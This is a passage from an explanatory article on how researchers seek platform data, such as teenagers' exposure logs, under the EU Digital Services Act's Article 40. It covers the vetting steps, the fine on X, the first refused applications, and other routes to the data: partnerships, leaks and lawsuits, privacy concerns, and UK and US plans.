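Researchers in the EU can now ask for most of this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out how researchers obtain non-public data. Its examples of what they may request include individual users' exposure histories, the data used to personalise recommendations, results of A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of a feature) and logs of changes to moderation systems. The examples don't include internal surveys or source code, but the list is not exhaustive, and Bekavac and Mayer point out that nothing in the law excludes code.

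### The two routes in Article 40

Article 40(12) of the DSA, in force since 2023, lets researchers apply directly to a platform for data anyone can see on its site, such as public posts. Article 40(4), which took full effect in October 2025, lets them obtain non-public data if a national regulator vets them first.

For platforms based in Ireland, that regulator is Coimisiún na Meán. According to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure, and must show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must also make their results publicly available free of charge.

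An application for the exposure logs of fifteen-year-olds on TikTok would go through these steps:

1. The researchers describe the data they want and why they need it, and submit the application through an online portal that the Commission runs. They can send it to the regulator in their own country or to the Irish one.
2. The Irish regulator decides, because TikTok has its European base in Ireland. It has 80 working days, which it can extend if it gives reasons.
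3. If it approves, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request", which sets the date and conditions of access.
4. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has another 15 to answer.
5. If TikTok is still unhappy, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and a failed mediation leaves its decision standing.

TikTok can ask for changes on only two grounds. The first is that it doesn't have the data. The regulator then considers whether the problem is real and whether it is permanent. The second is that access would create a significant weakness in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator then weighs how likely and serious the damage would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. The European Commission says commercial considerations don't automatically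 justify a refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions.

If every step took the maximum time, including mediation, the process would last nearly eight months, even without an extension. The ranking would probably have changed by then, so the researchers would need to ask for records of past settings as well as past feeds.

Researchers also have to request data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these are "underdeveloped and highly superficial so far", according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The law also doesn't define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by interpreting the word to mean aggregated, anonymised sets of numbers. Aggregates would be of little use for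 finding a harm confined to a small group.

Researchers have particular difficulty justifying access to data when nobody has defined the harm they are looking for. A researcher who suspects that dieting videos cluster in some teenagers' feeds can explain why the logs are necessary. One who wants to search the same logs for other, unknown problems has a much weaker case, although that search might be more valuable.

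### Public data and the fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The rest was for the blue checkmark and X's advertising archive.

The details came out because the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the decision and published it in January 2026 as evidence of European censorship. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) reply that the data in question was already public, and that anyone could get the same access by paying X $5,000 a month. Neither author is neutral, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, whose own requests X had blocked, and Seiling coordinates a project that monitors such requests. But they take much of their account from the Commission's findings, some of which rest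 on X's internal documents.

For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission of only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. X would ask an applicant for more information on one point and then reject the application on another.

X also read the law narrowly. It turned away researchers outside the EU and argued that studies of how people misused X weren't about systemic risk, because they didn't concern the platform's design. The Commission rejected both positions. It also decided that researchers seeking public data don't need to belong to an institution, that X can't charge them, and that exploratory studies can qualify.

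The decision's findings on scraping may be the most useful part for auditors. The Commission found that X could not use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data, and that these researchers didn't need X's permission first. It's less clear whether the finding protects test accounts, since a personalised feed is visible only to the account that receives it. Bruns notes that platforms and researchers still dispute what counts as public.

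X had 90 working days to correct its handling of researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

Meta and TikTok face similar accusations. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither company gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta disagreed that it had broken the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*. In November 2026, Meta avoided a fine over another part of the case, which did not concern researchers' access to data, by promising to make illegal posts easier for users to report, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

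### The first applications for non-public data

Goanta and Iamnitchi were among the first to try the other route. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not supply, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened.

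The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria, including those on data security and on why the team needed data for the periods it requested. The team failed to prove that its members were university researchers, because it submitted documents in a language that isn't one of the regulator's official languages.

Goanta and Iamnitchi had prepared the application to the standard that had won them research grants. They now think applying should be treated as a legal proceeding, with the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff involved from the start. They accept some of the blame because they applied before the regulators had published guidance. They also defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data.

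Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official as saying that the process was improving but no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Weller told the conference that regulators still hadn't approved any application. Article 40(4) had therefore produced no findings, on recommenders or any other subject, nearly eleven months after the portal opened.

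One reason may be that so much of the work falls on one regulator. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The route could still succeed despite its slow start. The Commission took about seventeen months to fine X after issuing its preliminary findings, and later applicants can learn from each refusal what the regulator expects. The main test will come when a platform resists an approved request.

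### Partnerships, leaks and lawsuits

Most of what outsiders know from inside the platforms has come by other routes.

| Route | What it has unlocked | Who controlled the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election | Academics, within limits set by Meta |
| Whistleblower | Facebook's research on its 2018 ranking change and on teenagers | Facebook's staff, who did the research, and Frances Haugen, who chose what to copy |
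| Litigation | Instagram's survey of bad experiences, and other internal documents | Lawyers trying to prove or disprove liability |
| Article 40(4) | Nothing by mid-September 2026 | Researchers, if a regulator approves |

A partnership with a company can give researchers an experiment designed for their question, which a leak can't, but they have to trust the company's data. Facebook had given academics a large dataset on how users interacted with links. In September 2021, the New York Times reported that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users, the ones whose political leanings the company couldn't detect. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

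An omission like this can distort results badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that false news makes up 4% of what politically active users see and 1% of what everyone else sees. If the two groups are the same size and see the same number of posts, the true average is 2.5%, but a dataset that leaves out the second group gives 4%.

The researchers had no access to Facebook's full records, so they could not check the dataset directly. Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino, found the error because the dataset's figures didn't match those in a report Facebook had just published on its most viewed content. If Facebook had not published that report, or had made the same mistake in it, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

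Whistleblowers and lawsuits bring out documents that the company wrote for its own use, so it had less reason to make itself look good in them. But these documents cover only what the company chose to study. If nobody at Instagram had asked teenagers how they felt about their bodies, no leak could have revealed how the feeds of those who were unhappy with theirs differed. Whistleblowers also copy only what looks important to them, and lawyers present what helps their side. Researchers can't plan a study around either source.

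Lawsuits can also be settled before a trial that might have made more of a company's documents public. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement of American litigation over harm to young users, subject to a court's approval. Boutopoulou reports that it includes default time limits for teenagers and restrictions on late-night use, and asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Time limits reduce how long teenagers scroll but don't necessarily change what the ranking selects for them, so outsiders would need exposure logs from before and after the change to see whether feeds improved.

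### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The strongest reason to restrict exposure logs is that a record of what someone watched can reveal an illness, a sexual orientation or a plan to leave a spouse. Removing names is not enough, because anyone who knows a few of the videos a person watched might be able to identify that person's history. Platforms can also point to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users that ended up with a political consultancy.

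European privacy law doesn't forbid the sharing, however. The European Commission's regulation treats Article 40(4) as a legal obligation on platforms, which gives them a lawful basis for handing over personal data. Researchers need their own lawful basis and must show that they have assessed the risks to the people in the data.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) has no chapter on researcher access, where more detailed advice would help. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, adopted the guidelines in September 2026. In discussing recommenders, the board warns that showing someone particular content could count as an automated decision under privacy law if the consequences are serious. The same feeds may therefore create privacy problems for platforms as well as for researchers.

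Platforms also worry about trade secrets and about spammers gaming the ranking. According to Bruns' notes, Weller replied that platforms regularly sell data they describe as too sensitive for academics. That is a fair answer for posts, but a weaker one for exposure logs and ranking settings, which those customers don't buy.

The usual compromise is a secure processing environment, a computer system in which researchers can analyse the data without taking it away. Either the platform or a third party can run the system. A regulator can require one if the data is sensitive enough. Each researcher then has a personal login, the operator keeps a record of all access, and the system must have enough computing power for the project. Platforms must also supply codebooks and other documentation, and can't add their own restrictions on how researchers analyse the data.

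A secure room protects data from leaks but doesn't show that researchers received the right data. An extract with half the users missing would look just as complete there as it did on the researchers' own computers. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to be identified and ask whether their records are in the extract. If half of all users were missing, the chance that ten randomly chosen volunteers would all be present is about one in 1,000. By the rule of three, detecting a 1% gap would take about 300 volunteers. The volunteers would have to be representative, though. People who join research projects may be unusually interested in politics, and those were the users Facebook had left in.

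Secrecy also causes problems after the analysis. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that if only the research team may see the data, reviewers can't test the findings and other academics can't reproduce them. They suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review.

Applying for data takes money and staff. Applicants need legal advice and security that meets a recognised international standard, and they must apply separately for each platform, so comparing TikTok, Instagram and YouTube requires three applications. Large universities can probably manage that, but small ones may not have the staff. Regulators also have limited resources, and poorly prepared applications take up time they could spend on better ones. A shared research centre with its own secure environment and lawyers could spread the cost, and GESIS has begun to advise applicants.

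### Plans in Britain and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the British government to create a similar system for researchers studying online safety, but it has not yet done so. A taskforce funded by Smart Data Research UK, a public programme, spent a year considering how to use this power. In its report, lead author Boutopoulou says that no single mechanism will meet every need and proposes developing three at once.

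The taskforce would make scraping safer with clearer guidance and later with legal protection for research in the public interest. It also wants to standardise data donation and eventually have volunteers' data arrive continuously. Finally, it wants an independent body, established by law, to obtain non-public data from platforms and provide it to researchers. The body would take longest to set up, because the government still has to settle how to fund and govern it, what technology it would use and how it would deal with platforms.

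Exposure logs, which record what users were shown, matter most for studying unintended harms. Scraping mainly collects posts, and data donation covers only people who volunteer. An intermediary that held exposure logs could also check a platform's data once for all the researchers it served, if it were given the necessary powers.

In the United States, researchers have no comparable federal right to platforms' internal data. Senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but it has not become law. For now, American researchers may have a better chance of getting data under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers can apply from anywhere in the world if they meet the criteria and study risks in the EU. An American team could therefore request the feeds of fifteen-year-olds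 in France, but would have trouble justifying the same request for Ohio.
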